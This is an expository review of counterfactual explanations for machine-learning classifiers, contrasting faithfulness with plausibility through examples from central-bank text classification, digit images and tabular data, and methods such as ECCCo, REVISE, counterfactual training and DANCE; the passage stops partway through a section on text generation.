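# Faithfulness and plausibility in counterfactual explanations for specialist fields

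## What are counterfactual explanations, and what do faithfulness and plausibility mean?

A counterfactual explanation, or counterfactual, is a changed version of an input that shows what would have made a model decide differently. The model is usually a classifier, a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a person who is refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and learns that £45,000 would have been enough. The applicant learns how the decision depends on facts outside the model, such as income, without needing to know anything about its internals, which may include millions of numbers. That can help the applicant understand the decision, contest it, or get a better one next time.

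With text, the counterfactual is a rewritten passage. For example, the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets interest rates in the United States, and researchers train classifiers to label sentences from its minutes, press conferences and speeches as hawkish, dovish or neutral. Hawkish sentences point towards tighter monetary policy (higher interest rates), dovish ones towards looser policy, and neutral ones towards neither. One hawkish sentence reports the members' belief that "the risks remained weighted toward rising inflation". Dobiczek, Altmeyer and Liem (2025), in *Natural Language Counterfactual Explanations in Financial Text Classification*, print a rewrite of it that ends "the risks were balanced" and is meant to be classified as neutral. The unchanged sentence is called the original, and neutral is the target class. The program that produces the rewrite is the generator, which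 here was a prompt to the language model GPT-4o. A second model used to generate counterfactuals for the classifier is called a surrogate model.

Classifiers make many mistakes on this task. *LabelFusion-TS* (Schlee, Lukassen and Weisser, 2026) combines a fine-tuned text model, a prompted large language model and market data. The system was trained on sentences up to 2015 and tested on 418 later ones. Its weighted F1, a score that combines precision and recall over the three classes, was 70.2%, compared with 64.1% for the large language model alone. Many of the decisions an analyst might want explained will therefore be wrong, and a good explanation of a wrong decision should expose the mistake, even if the explanation looks odd.

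### Searching for the smallest change that works

Many inputs would get a different decision. Wachter and colleagues want the one that changes the original as little as possible, which they call the "closest possible world", a phrase from the philosophy of counterfactual statements. They turn this into a search:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\big(f_w(x')-y'\big)^2+d(x_i,x')$$

- $x_i$ is the original and $x'$ is the candidate counterfactual.
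- $f_w$ is the model, with its weights $w$ held fixed. Training changes the weights to fit the data; this search changes the input and leaves the weights alone.
- $(f_w(x')-y')^2$ is the loss. It measures how far the model's output for the candidate still is from the desired output $y'$, and it falls to zero when the two agree.
- $d(x_i,x')$ is the distance between the candidate and the original.
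- $\lambda$ sets how heavily the loss counts against the distance. In practice the search runs repeatedly, with a larger $\lambda$ each time, until the output is close enough to the target.

Later work tends to write the objective as a loss towards the target class plus a weighted cost, $\text{yloss}+\lambda\,\text{cost}$, where the cost in the simplest case is the distance from the original. *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues, 2023) uses this form. The trade-off is the same as in the 2017 formula, but $\lambda$ now weights the cost instead of the loss, so a large $\lambda$ keeps the counterfactual near the original rather than pushing it towards the target.

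A lot hangs on the choice of distance. Wachter and colleagues recommend adding up the absolute change in each feature, divided by that feature's median absolute deviation (a measure of how much the feature normally varies):

$$d(x_i,x')=\sum_{k}\frac{|x_{i,k}-x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}$$

The division lets a feature that varies widely change more for the same penalty. Summing absolute values also tends to leave most features unchanged, which makes the result easier to explain.

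They also show that, with a careless choice of distance measure, a solution to the formula can describe a person who could not exist. Their model predicted first-year law school grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. With plain squared distance, the search returned people whose race was 0.3 or −1.0, although the data contained only 0 and 1. When the researchers forced race to a permitted value, the search returned grade-point averages of −1.6 and 8.4. Scaling each feature by its normal spread brought the grades back into the usual range.

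With images, the same search can produce an adversarial perturbation, a change too small for a person to notice that still moves the image into another class. Wachter and colleagues regard this as a counterfactual under another name, and they warn that a counterfactual's coming from a *possible* world matters at least as much as its closeness to the original. Words can't be changed by tiny amounts the way an income can, so counterfactual generators for text need other ways to search for a small change that produces a new label.

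### What makes a counterfactual good

The flip rate is the share of counterfactuals that the classifier assigns to the target class. For $N$ counterfactuals with target classes $y_i'$, it is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i')=y_i'\big]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the label matches and 0 if it doesn't. (Some papers call this validity or success rate.) Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, use a slightly looser formula that counts any change of label. Their tasks had two classes, so nothing turned on it. With three classes the formulas come apart: a rewrite that aimed at neutral and came out dovish is a success for one and a failure for the other.

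Minimality is how little of the original has changed. For text, a common measure is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one string into the other. Kalyvas and colleagues divide this distance by the length of the longer text. They also measure how similar the two texts are in meaning, since a small edit can change the meaning a great deal.

A text is fluent if it is well formed and reads naturally, whatever its content. "The risks remained weighted toward price stability" is fluent, but it would puzzle a central banker because price stability is the goal of the policy, not a risk.

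Plausibility can be statistical or expert. Statistical plausibility is how closely a counterfactual resembles real examples of the target class, for instance how close its numerical representation is to those of real neutral sentences. Expert plausibility is how far specialists judge that the counterfactual makes sense in their field and fits the target class. A computer can measure statistical plausibility for thousands of sentences overnight, but assessing expert plausibility needs central bankers to review them. A sentence that combines familiar phrases in a senseless way could score well on statistical plausibility and still be rated poorly by the experts.

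### Reflecting the model and convincing the reader

None of these measures shows whether the explanation is true of the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) give the standard statement of this problem in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausible if it convinces people. An explanation can have either property without the other. In their example, a program trained on explanations that people wrote learns to produce text that sounds right, but nothing ensures that the text reflects what the model did.

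Their "plausible" describes the whole explanation, and expert plausibility is similar. Statistical plausibility is less similar because it concerns whether an input looks real, regardless of whether anyone finds it convincing.

Jacovi and Goldberg think that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the actual basis of the prediction. They also argue that people should not help score faithfulness, because anyone who could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation.

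Better decisions by users don't prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a made-up system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and do better at their task, even though the highlights contain no information about how the model decides. This argument seems right, and it matters for any study that relies on expert ratings, because these measure how plausible experts find an explanation, however well they know their field.

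They also treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies the model and so loses something, so they prefer to ask whether it is faithful enough for a given use. In *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence*, Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2025) apply both terms to biomedicine and rank faithfulness above plausibility. They hold that faithfulness has to be built in, while plausibility is important but not essential.

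### Three things that researchers call faithfulness

Researchers agree on the broad idea of faithfulness but not on how to test it. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) note in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* that the term has no universally accepted definition. At least three definitions are in use for counterfactuals.

Kalyvas and colleagues ask a language model to classify a text, edit the text so that its own answer would change, and then classify the edited version. Their faithfulness score is the flip rate, the share of edited texts for which the model's answer changes. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning* (2026) applies a similar test to written explanations. The model edits its explanation to support another answer, and the original explanation counts as faithful if the model's prediction changes to that answer.

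Checking whether an edit flips the model's prediction is easy, and a flip confirms that the edited text lies on the other side of the model's decision boundary. But very different edits can pass this test. Altmeyer and colleagues trained a classifier on handwritten digits and used three generators to turn the same nine into a seven. The classifier labelled all three results as sevens with high probability, so the flip rate cannot tell them apart. One was almost indistinguishable from the original nine, and another looked like an adversarial example. The most convincing seven came from a generator that relied on a surrogate model, so its realism may owe more to the surrogate than to the classifier.

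Altmeyer and colleagues instead define a counterfactual as faithful if it matches what the model has learned about the class, which they make precise by comparing probability distributions. Suppose the FOMC classifier has wrongly learned to treat any sentence containing "balanced" as neutral. Then "the risks remained weighted toward balanced inflation" might be a faithful counterfactual. The sentence is nonsense, but it exposes what the classifier has learned, whereas a polished rewrite by a surrogate model could hide the fault.

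**The explanation names the causes of the decision.** Gat and colleagues start from the effect of a concept $T$, such as the direction of the inflation risk, on the output of the model $f$:

$$\text{CaCE}_f(T,t,t')=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x')\mid do(T=t')\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[f(x')\mid do(T=t)\big]$$

The *do* marks an intervention, in which somebody sets the concept to a new value. This is different from collecting sentences that already have that value, since those may differ in other ways too. An explanation method is "order-faithful" if, whenever it ranks one change above another, the higher-ranked change has the larger effect. For a hiring model, the method would have to correctly identify whether gender or experience moves the score more. Gat and colleagues treat this as a necessary condition for faithfulness, so a method that meets it isn't guaranteed to be faithful.

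A single rewrite that flips a classifier's label is weak evidence about what caused the flip. The GPT-4o rewrite of the FOMC sentence changed the wording about risks, but it also replaced "the latter" with "the statement". Most people would guess that the wording about risks caused the flip, but the flip alone can't confirm this, and the guess might be wrong if the classifier relies on unusual cues.

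*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. In *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) treat a counterfactual $x'$ as a claim that no input closer to the original has a different label. One can test this claim by sampling those closer inputs and counting how many keep the original label. On this view, if a generator misses a smaller edit that flips the label, its counterfactual is a false claim about the model, even though its own edit also flips the label.

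From here on, faithfulness means how well an explanation reflects what the model has learned and uses. This is closest to Altmeyer and colleagues' definition and also allows for the causal one. A flipped label counts only towards the flip rate, not towards faithfulness. Where a study uses the word in another sense, that sense appears beside the result.

### Why specialist fields are harder

Researchers have built and tested most text generators on everyday material such as film reviews, where swapping "dull" for "gripping" changes the class and any reader can check the result. Changes to central bank language are harder to check. Replacing "rising inflation" with "economic weakness" in the sentence about risks changes it from hawkish to dovish, while leaving the grammar and most of the words intact. *A Comparative Analysis of Instruction Fine-Tuning LLMs for Financial Text Classification*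 (2024) gives "increase" as an example of a word that can be dovish or hawkish depending on context. An increase in unemployment and an increase in prices call for opposite policies.

The meaning of some phrases also depends on when they are used. In June 2019 the Committee promised to "act as appropriate to sustain the expansion", and the benchmark that Schlee and colleagues use labels that sentence dovish. A sentence from 2000 about updating ranges for money growth "as appropriate" is labelled neutral. Schlee and colleagues point out that the promise to act could mean tightening or easing, depending on how interest rates had been moving.

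Lay readers are unlikely to catch errors here. *Op-Fed* (2025) quotes a sentence from the same benchmark about falls in employment and industrial production that were still sizable but smaller than earlier in 2009. It sounds like good news, but it is labeled dovish. In another, yields on inflation-indexed Treasury securities rose more sharply than those on ordinary ones. That sentence is labeled hawkish, though a bond trader might object because the gap between the two yields, a common gauge of expected inflation, was narrowing. Experts also struggle when they lack context. In *CB-LMs*, Gambacorta, Kwon and colleagues (2024) give "the policy path remains data-dependent" as an example that even a specialist may find hard to classify. Fluency ratings won't reveal these problems. In the study by Dobiczek and colleagues, lay raters and central bank staff largely agreed on fluency, but the staff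 found the same kind of rewrites implausible.

The language models inside many generators can also be weak on specialist phrases. Gambacorta and colleagues, at the Bank for International Settlements, hid one word in each of 100 central banking idioms, such as "asset purchase program", and asked models to fill the gap. The general models RoBERTa and BERT got 60 and 53 right, while versions retrained on central bank speeches and research papers got about 90. These are small models from 2018 and 2019, so the figures are weak evidence about the best current systems, which are much larger. They do apply to models of the size and age that many published generators and classifiers use.

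Filling in idioms is easier than judging policy. The best retrained version of RoBERTa classified about 84% of FOMC sentences correctly, compared with 81% for the original, and retraining BERT brought no clear gain. A generator that handles idioms badly will misuse them for reasons unrelated to the classifier. But if the classifier handles them badly, a faithful counterfactual ought to look wrong to a central banker.

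## Must an explanation give up faithfulness to become plausible?

It takes an expert to judge a sentence about interest rates, but anyone can recognise a seven. The three sevens that Altmeyer and colleagues made from one nine are therefore a good place to see faithfulness and plausibility come apart. Their classifier was a simple neural network that got more than 90% of its test images right, and they took no steps to protect it against misleading inputs. The images differ because the three generators work differently:

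- The search that Wachter and colleagues proposed tries only to stay close to the original, so it produced a near-copy of the nine.
- A generator by Schut and colleagues (2021) keeps changing the most influential pixels until the classifier is confident. This gives realistic results if the classifier is confident only about realistic inputs. This classifier wasn't so discriminating, and the result looked like an adversarial example.
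- REVISE, a method by Joshi and colleagues (2019), searches with the help of a surrogate model. It produced a convincing seven.

All three images flip the label. Someone who saw only the REVISE image might conclude that the classifier has accurately learned what a seven looks like, but the near-copy of the nine suggests that it hasn't.

Altmeyer (2024) concedes in *ECCCos from the Black Box* that most people would pick the REVISE image to show an audience, but objects that the classifier also classifies the other two images as sevens. Its acceptance of a convincing seven proves only that it has learned something about sevens, and people who never see the odd images may trust it more than they should.

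### Where the realism comes from

REVISE uses a surrogate model called a variational autoencoder. Its encoder compresses an image into a short code, and its decoder turns a code back into an image. Because the autoencoder learned from real digits, its decoder tends to produce images that look like digits. REVISE encodes the original nine, then adjusts the code rather than the pixels until the classifier labels the decoded image a seven.

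The classifier guides this search, but the decoder limits what the search can find. For example, a classifier might recognise sevens by a single pixel in the top left corner. REVISE could still return a realistic seven for it, as long as the decoder's sevens usually include that pixel. The picture would then contain the pixel that caused the decision along with a lot of detail that the classifier ignores, and a viewer couldn't tell from the picture which part had mattered.

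### Explanations that double as attacks

The near-copy of the nine has the opposite problem. It works like an adversarial example, an input altered so that a model gets it wrong. Freiesleben (2020) points out in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* that solving the same optimisation problem can produce both adversarial examples and counterfactuals. In both cases, the goal is a nearby input that the model classifies differently. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, call the two formally equivalent and place the difference in semantics, meaning what the change represents.

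In a simple case the equivalence is easy to derive. Suppose that, close to the original, the model's score is linear, $f(x)=w\cdot x+b$, and the label changes where the score crosses zero. The shortest step that brings the score to a target value $s$ is

$$\delta=\frac{s-f(x)}{\|w\|^2}\,w$$

With $w=(3,4)$, a score of −5 and a target of 0, the step is $(0.6, 0.8)$, which has length 1 and raises the score by 5. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) shows that the search by Wachter and colleagues and two well-known attacks, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, all produce this step under suitable settings. Real networks are only approximately linear, and only over short distances, so the result applies best to small changes, which are the kind that a search for the closest counterfactual tends to find.

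Explanations and attacks remain linked when a surrogate model is added. Pawelczyk and colleagues also compared C-CHVAE, a generator that searches an autoencoder's codes much as REVISE does, with an attack that searches a generative model's codes for natural-looking adversarial examples. If both use the same generative model and every feature can change, they solve the same problem. A realistic appearance is therefore not enough to show that an image is an explanation rather than an attack.

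Freiesleben distinguishes counterfactuals from adversarial examples by checking whether the classifier's output matches the true label. In one example, a bank's program refuses a loan. The applicant might learn that a salary €5,000 higher and one fewer outstanding loan would have been enough, which is a useful counterfactual. She might also discover that claiming two more pets on the form gets the loan approved. Her circumstances haven't changed, so the approval is a mistake and the altered form is an adversarial example. Likewise, the near-copy of the nine is still a nine, so the classifier is wrong about it, while it is right about the REVISE image. Freiesleben also requires a counterfactual to be as close to the original as possible, but gives an adversarial example more leeway. Checking the true label works well for digits, but for a rewritten sentence from central bank minutes, an expert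 has to supply that label.

Researchers disagree about why adversarial examples exist, and the reason affects how much these examples reveal about a classifier. Freiesleben reviews several accounts. Szegedy and colleagues (2014) place them in improbable regions that the training and test data never reach. Ilyas and colleagues (2019) trace them to patterns in the data that predict the class but are fragile, and that people don't use. If Ilyas and colleagues are right about the digit classifier, the near-copy of the nine shows evidence the classifier uses, and a generator that discards it for looking wrong discards a true explanation. On Szegedy and colleagues' account, the image is weaker evidence of what the classifier has learned about sevens, though anyone responsible for the classifier would still want to know about it.

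### Two distributions and two distances

Altmeyer and colleagues define faithfulness and plausibility using probability distributions. Let $y^+$ be the target class and $\theta$ the model's parameters.

- A counterfactual $x'$ is plausible if $x'\sim p(x\mid y^+)$. It could have come from the true distribution of inputs in the target class.
- It is faithful if $x'\sim p_\theta(x\mid y^+)$. It could have come from the distribution that the model has learned for that class.

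This is statistical plausibility, which doesn't involve experts. The two definitions differ only in the subscript $\theta$. If the model has learned the target class perfectly, the distributions are the same and every faithful counterfactual is also plausible. Faithfulness and plausibility can conflict when the distributions differ.

A classifier takes inputs and returns labels, so it isn't obvious how to draw an input from "the distribution it has learned". Altmeyer and colleagues borrow a method from energy-based modelling. Just before it calculates probabilities, a classifier gives each class a raw score called a logit. They define the energy of an input, $\mathcal{E}_\theta(x\mid y^+)$, as the negative of the target class's logit, so the inputs that the model associates most strongly with the class have the lowest energy. Sampling starts from a random input and repeats the step

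$$x_{j+1}=x_j-\frac{\epsilon_j^2}{2}\nabla_x\mathcal{E}_\theta(x_j\mid y^+)+\epsilon_j r_j$$

where $\epsilon_j$ is the step size and $r_j$ is random noise. Each step moves the input towards lower energy, and the noise keeps the samples from all ending up in the same place. After many steps the input is approximately a draw from $p_\theta(x\mid y^+)$.

Let $X$ be a set of real examples of the target class and $\hat X_\theta$ a set of samples from the model. The scores are then average distances.

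$$\text{impl}(x')=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\text{dist}(x',x)\qquad \text{unfaith}(x')=\frac{1}{|\hat X_\theta|}\sum_{x\in \hat X_\theta}\text{dist}(x',x)$$

Lower is better for both. For an example with a single feature, put the original at 0 and the decision boundary at 0.5. Real examples of the target class lie at 4, 5 and 6, but the model has learned the class badly and its own samples lie at 1, 2 and 3. The candidates 0.6, 2 and 5 all flip the label:

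| Candidate | Distance from original | Implausibility | Unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.0 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.67 | 3.0 |

The candidate at 2, for instance, is on average 3.0 from the real examples (distances of 2, 3 and 4) and 0.67 from the model's samples (distances of 1, 0 and 1). A search for the closest counterfactual would return about 0.6, which is typical of neither the real class nor what the model has learned. A good surrogate model would lead the search to 5, which is an excellent example of the class but a poor guide to what this model has learned.

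The scores only roughly capture the definitions. A candidate at 4 matches a real example but still gets an implausibility of 1.0, worse than the 0.67 at 5, because average distance is lower in the middle. If the target class had two clusters, one at 0 and one at 10, every point from 0 to 10 would score 5, including those in the empty space between the clusters. Neutral sentences in central bank minutes may well form several clusters, since a sentence can be neutral because the risks balance or because it concerns procedure.

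### Do the impossibility theorems settle the matter?

No candidate in the table scores well on both faithfulness and plausibility, which might suggest a general law. Recent impossibility theorems for counterfactuals can appear to prove one. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) list nine properties, or axioms, that one might want from an explanation method, and identify the combinations that no method can satisfy for every classifier and every input.

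Success, Novelty and Strong Validity are one combination of requirements that cannot all be met. Success means that there is always an explanation. Novelty means that the explanation contains only feature values that the original input lacks. Strong Validity means that any input with those values gets a different class from the original, whatever its other features. Suppose a lender looks only at whether applicants have a job and whether they own a home. It refuses people with neither, approves people with both, and sends everyone else to manual review. An applicant with a home and no job goes to review. The only values this applicant lacks are "job" and "no home", but someone with a job and no home also goes to review. Neither value therefore guarantees a different outcome, nor do both together, so no explanation satisfies both Novelty and Strong Validity, and Success fails.

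This is a real limit, but it has nothing to do with the conflict between faithfulness and plausibility. None of the nine axioms refers to the distribution of the data or the one the model has learned. Amgoud and Cooper list plausibility among the further properties that can help identify reasonable methods within each family the axioms define. They use the phrase "faithful ranking" for an ordering that puts changes that both introduce new values and alter the class ahead of all others. That is much closer to the flip rate than to faithfulness.

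In the one-feature example, the conflict comes from the model. If further training moved the model's samples from 1, 2 and 3 to 3, 4 and 5, a candidate at 4 would have an unfaithfulness of 0.67 and an implausibility of 1.0, both close to the best possible.

### A generator that uses only the classifier

Altmeyer and colleagues built a generator on this idea, called ECCCo (Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals). It puts faithfulness first and lets a counterfactual be only as plausible as the classifier allows. In its basic form it searches for the input $x'$ that minimises

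$$L_{\text{clf}}(x';y^+)+\lambda_1\,\text{cost}(x')+\lambda_2\,\mathcal{E}_\theta(x'\mid y^+)+\lambda_3\,\Omega\big(C_\theta(x';\alpha)\big)$$

- $L_{\text{clf}}$ is an ordinary classification loss. It pushes the candidate into the target class.
- $\text{cost}(x')$ is the distance from the original, as in the search by Wachter and colleagues.
- $\mathcal{E}_\theta(x'\mid y^+)$ is the energy. It draws the candidate towards inputs that the model strongly associates with the target class.
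- $\Omega$ penalises uncertainty, which it measures by the number of labels that the model can't rule out.

The uncertainty term uses conformal prediction, which turns a model's rough confidence into a set of credible labels. The researcher sets aside some labelled data and calculates, for each example, how badly the correct label fits the model's output. A cutoff then excludes the worst-fitting share of these scores, $\alpha$. For a new input, the set $C_\theta$ contains every label whose score is within the cutoff. An ambiguous sentence might get the set {neutral, dovish}, and a clear one just {neutral}. The penalty is $\max(0,\text{size}-\kappa)$, so with $\kappa=1$ a single credible label costs nothing. (ECCCo uses a smoothed version of the set size, since a gradient search can't work with whole numbers.)

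In the one-feature example, the distance term would pull the candidate towards 0, the energy term would pull it towards the model's own samples around 2, and the uncertainty term would push it away from the boundary at 0.5. No term would pull it towards the real examples at 5, so any realism in ECCCo's result has to come from the classifier.

### What happens when the classifier improves

The clearest test used a table of California housing data and two classifiers. One was an ensemble of ordinary neural networks, which averages their predictions. The other was an ensemble of joint energy models, which learn to generate realistic inputs for each class as well as to classify them. ECCCo+ is a variant of ECCCo that searches in a version of the data with fewer dimensions.

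| Classifier | Generator | Unfaithfulness | Implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | Wachter | 4.04 | 1.13 |
| | REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 |
| | ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 |
| | ECCCo+ | 3.88 | 1.20 |
| Joint energy ensemble | Wachter | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| | REVISE | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| | ECCCo | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| | ECCCo+ | 1.28 | 0.60 |

With the ordinary ensemble, one has to choose between faithfulness and plausibility. ECCCo is the most faithful method and by far the least plausible. REVISE is the most plausible, but hardly more faithful than the simple search by Wachter and colleagues. The conflict shrinks when the model has learned the data well. With the joint energy ensemble it almost disappears, since ECCCo and REVISE differ by at most 0.01 on unfaithfulness and 0.10 on implausibility.

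REVISE's implausibility hardly changes between the two classifiers, at 0.58 and 0.59. That makes sense if its realism comes from the autoencoder, but someone who judged the classifiers by how realistic their REVISE counterfactuals looked would think them equally good. ECCCo's implausibility falls from 1.94 to 0.69, so its output does reflect the difference. Altmeyer saw the same pattern in the digit example, where ECCCo turned the original nine into gradually more convincing sevens as he moved from a single ordinary network to an ensemble, then to a joint energy model, and finally to an ensemble of joint energy models. One of the propositions accompanying his doctoral thesis, *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourse for Trustworthy AI* (2026), reads "Inducing plausibility at all costs is a misguided paradigm for explainable AI."

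Unfaithfulness scores are not quite comparable between classifiers, because each classifier has its own set of samples, and one with widely scattered samples will give any candidate a high average distance. This complicates the finding that changing the classifier more than halves unfaithfulness, while changing the generator within the ordinary ensemble moves it by less than a tenth. The score also favors ECCCo, which searches for inputs with low energy, because it measures closeness to samples that the researchers obtained by lowering the energy. The energy term accounts for nearly all of ECCCo's advantage over the simple search by Wachter and colleagues on the ordinary ensemble. Without that term, ECCCo's unfaithfulness rises to 4.03, about the same as for the simple search.

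A high implausibility score is also ambiguous. On the ordinary ensemble, ECCCo scored worse than the simple search (1.94 against 1.13). Its counterfactuals might faithfully reflect a classifier that has learned the data badly. However, Altmeyer and colleagues also report that ECCCo sometimes overshoots when minimizing energy unless they restrain it, and an overshoot would look much the same. An odd counterfactual from ECCCo is therefore a reason to examine the classifier, but it doesn't prove that the classifier is at fault.

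There are further limits:

- **Gradients.** Sampling from the model requires its gradients, so this score can't assess decision trees, or a commercial model that users can reach only by sending it inputs.
- **The choice of distance.** For digits, Altmeyer and colleagues measured structural dissimilarity between images instead of ordinary distance. With the simple network, unfaithfulness then ranged only from 0.243 to 0.248 across all the generators. REVISE scored slightly better than ECCCo+ on plausibility, although the researchers thought that ECCCo+ produced much better images when they looked at them.
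- **The reading of the logits.** Adding the same amount to every class's logit leaves a classifier's probabilities unchanged but alters the energies. If that amount varies from input to input, two classifiers can agree on every probability and still have different "learned distributions". Faithfulness in this sense goes beyond anything one could discover from the classifier's decisions.
- **The threshold.** Altmeyer accepts that the definition needs refining, because it doesn't settle how probable a counterfactual has to be under the learned distribution before it counts as faithful.

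### Training the model to have plausible counterfactuals

If a bad model causes the conflict, one remedy is to fix the model. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, generate counterfactuals while the classifier is still learning and use them as feedback. In each round they pick some training examples, choose a target class for each at random, and search for counterfactuals with the classifier as it currently stands. They then update the classifier to minimise

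$$\text{yloss}(x,y)+\lambda_{\text{div}}\big[\mathcal{E}_\theta(x^+,y^+)-\mathcal{E}_\theta(x'_{CE},y^+)\big]+\lambda_{\text{adv}}\,\text{advloss}(x'_{AE},y)+\lambda_{\text{reg}}\,\text{ridge}$$

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong labels. The second compares a real example of the target class, $x^+$, with a finished counterfactual, $x'_{CE}$. Minimising it lowers the energy of the real example and raises that of the counterfactual, so the classifier associates the class more with real inputs and less with the odd inputs the search has found. As the counterfactuals become more realistic, the two effects cancel out. The third term trains the classifier to keep the original label for unfinished counterfactuals, $x'_{AE}$, which the search has changed only slightly. Models are trained to resist adversarial examples in the same way. The last term keeps the energies from growing too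 large.

The researchers tested this on nine datasets, using ECCCo to generate the counterfactuals and an ordinary network for comparison. Implausibility, measured by average distance, fell by a mean of 15.6%. Much of this fall came from artificial data, such as a set of concentric circles where it was 59%. On the five real datasets the mean fall was about 8%, with falls of roughly 10% on three sets of housing and credit data, 6% on handwritten digits and no significant change on census data. A second measure compares the whole set of counterfactuals with the whole set of real examples, which avoids the problem that averages have with clustered data. On that measure the four real tabular datasets improved by 25% to 63%, while the result for digits was too noisy to interpret.

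The new classifiers also resisted adversarial attacks much better. Strong attacks sometimes cut the ordinary network's accuracy almost to zero, while the new classifier held up well. Accuracy on normal data stayed about the same, except on one credit dataset, where it fell substantially.

With the new training, the flip rate fell from 99% to 68% on the census data and from 100% to 72% on data about credit card defaults, although it rose from 51% to 100% on the circles. Altmeyer and colleagues expected some decline, because the training removes easy, unrealistic ways to flip the label, and they note that longer searches raise the rate again. The lower rates complicate the plausibility results, which cover only counterfactuals that flipped the label and so exclude more than a quarter of the new classifier's attempts on the credit card data.

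When the researchers produced the feedback with REVISE, which uses an autoencoder as a surrogate model, instead of ECCCo, plausibility usually improved less and was more likely to get worse. This fits the view that realistic counterfactuals from an autoencoder contain less information about the classifier's faults, so the classifier learns less from them.

The method takes extra computing time and so far works only for classification. It also changes the classifier, so it can't explain decisions the original classifier has already made. If a bank retrained its loan model this way, it would get more sensible explanations of the new model, but they wouldn't show why the old model refused someone a loan last year. The bank wouldn't have to train from scratch, because using the method for only the second half of training also brought improvements.

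### Letting experts set the rules

Experts can instead restrict which changes the generator may propose, and leave the classifier alone. Bobek, Bałec and Nalepa (2026), in *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints*, do this with a method called DANCE. It represents knowledge about a field as a graph in which arrows connect features that depend on each other. In a well-known dataset on wine, for example, more residual sugar goes with less alcohol, so a counterfactual that raises the sugar and leaves the alcohol alone breaks a rule. The penalty for linear rules is

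$$L_{\text{plaus}}=\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{i\in V}(cf_i-v_i)^2,\qquad v_i=\sum_{p\in \text{Pa}(i)}w_{p\to i}\,cf_p$$

where $V$ is the set of features, $cf_i$ is the value of feature $i$ in the counterfactual, and $v_i$ is the value that the features pointing to it, $\text{Pa}(i)$, would predict. Other rules use conditional probabilities, such as a zero probability of pregnancy for a man. DANCE can learn the graph from data, take it from experts, or combine the two, and where they disagree the expert's rule wins. Plausibility in this study means obeying the graph, which is neither a comparison with real examples nor a rating by experts.

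Bobek and colleagues ran DANCE on 140 public datasets with and without the plausibility penalty. The penalty raised plausibility by about 20% and left the flip rate unchanged, but the classifier's probability for the target class dropped by 10%. The counterfactuals also changed more features, because altering one feature meant adjusting those that depend on it. The drop in probability may be a mild form of the conflict between faithfulness and plausibility, with the classifier less confident about feature combinations that fit the graph. These results don't test expert knowledge, however, because writing rules for 140 datasets wasn't feasible and DANCE learned all the graphs from data.

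Marketing specialists helped write the rules in a case study with FreshMail, a company that sends marketing emails. The rules covered emojis, numbers and emotional language in subject lines, and suitable sending times for different audiences. The researchers also barred DANCE from changing a campaign's topic or the composition of the message. The classifier predicted whether a campaign would do badly, and was right about 67% of the time. For 3,248 of 5,000 campaigns with a poor prediction (65%), DANCE found a permitted change that flipped the prediction. It changed the sending time far more often than anything else. For one cosmetics campaign, it suggested sending at 8 a.m. instead of 11 a.m. and removing the percentages and emojis from the subject line. These changes improve the classifier's prediction, but they might not lead more people to open the emails.

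Bobek and colleagues use "fidelity" to mean the flip rate, and they don't measure whether the counterfactuals match what the classifier has learned. There is reason to doubt that expert rules would improve that match. Suppose the FreshMail classifier had wrongly learned that any campaign about toys does badly. Changing the topic would expose the error, but DANCE can't change the topic, so it would suggest a new sending time or find nothing. The 1,752 campaigns without a successful change may therefore reveal more about the classifier than the 3,248 with one. For some of them, the classifier's prediction may depend on features that DANCE couldn't change, and repeating the search without the restrictions would be a simple way to check.

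## How are counterfactual texts generated?

DANCE can change a campaign's sending time from 11 a.m. to 8 a.m. because the time is a feature with known values. Text cannot be changed in the same way because words such as "elevated" and "low" are not points on a numeric scale.

A text classifier first turns each word into a list of numbers called an embedding. The gradient shows how to change those numbers to raise the score of the target class, so the search by Wachter and colleagues could in principle run on embeddings as it does on incomes. But real words occupy isolated points in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and a gradient step almost always ends between them. The classifier may give that point the target label, but nobody can read it as text. Rounding to the nearest real word often restores the original word, and therefore the original label.

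HotFlip, an adversarial attack from 2018, gets round this by using the gradient to rank swaps between real words, as McAleese and Keane explain in *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (2024). Let $e_w$ be the embedding of the current word, $e_v$ that of a candidate replacement, and $g$ the gradient of the target class's score at the current word. The estimated gain from the swap is then roughly

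$$\text{gain}(w\to v)\approx(e_v-e_w)\cdot g$$

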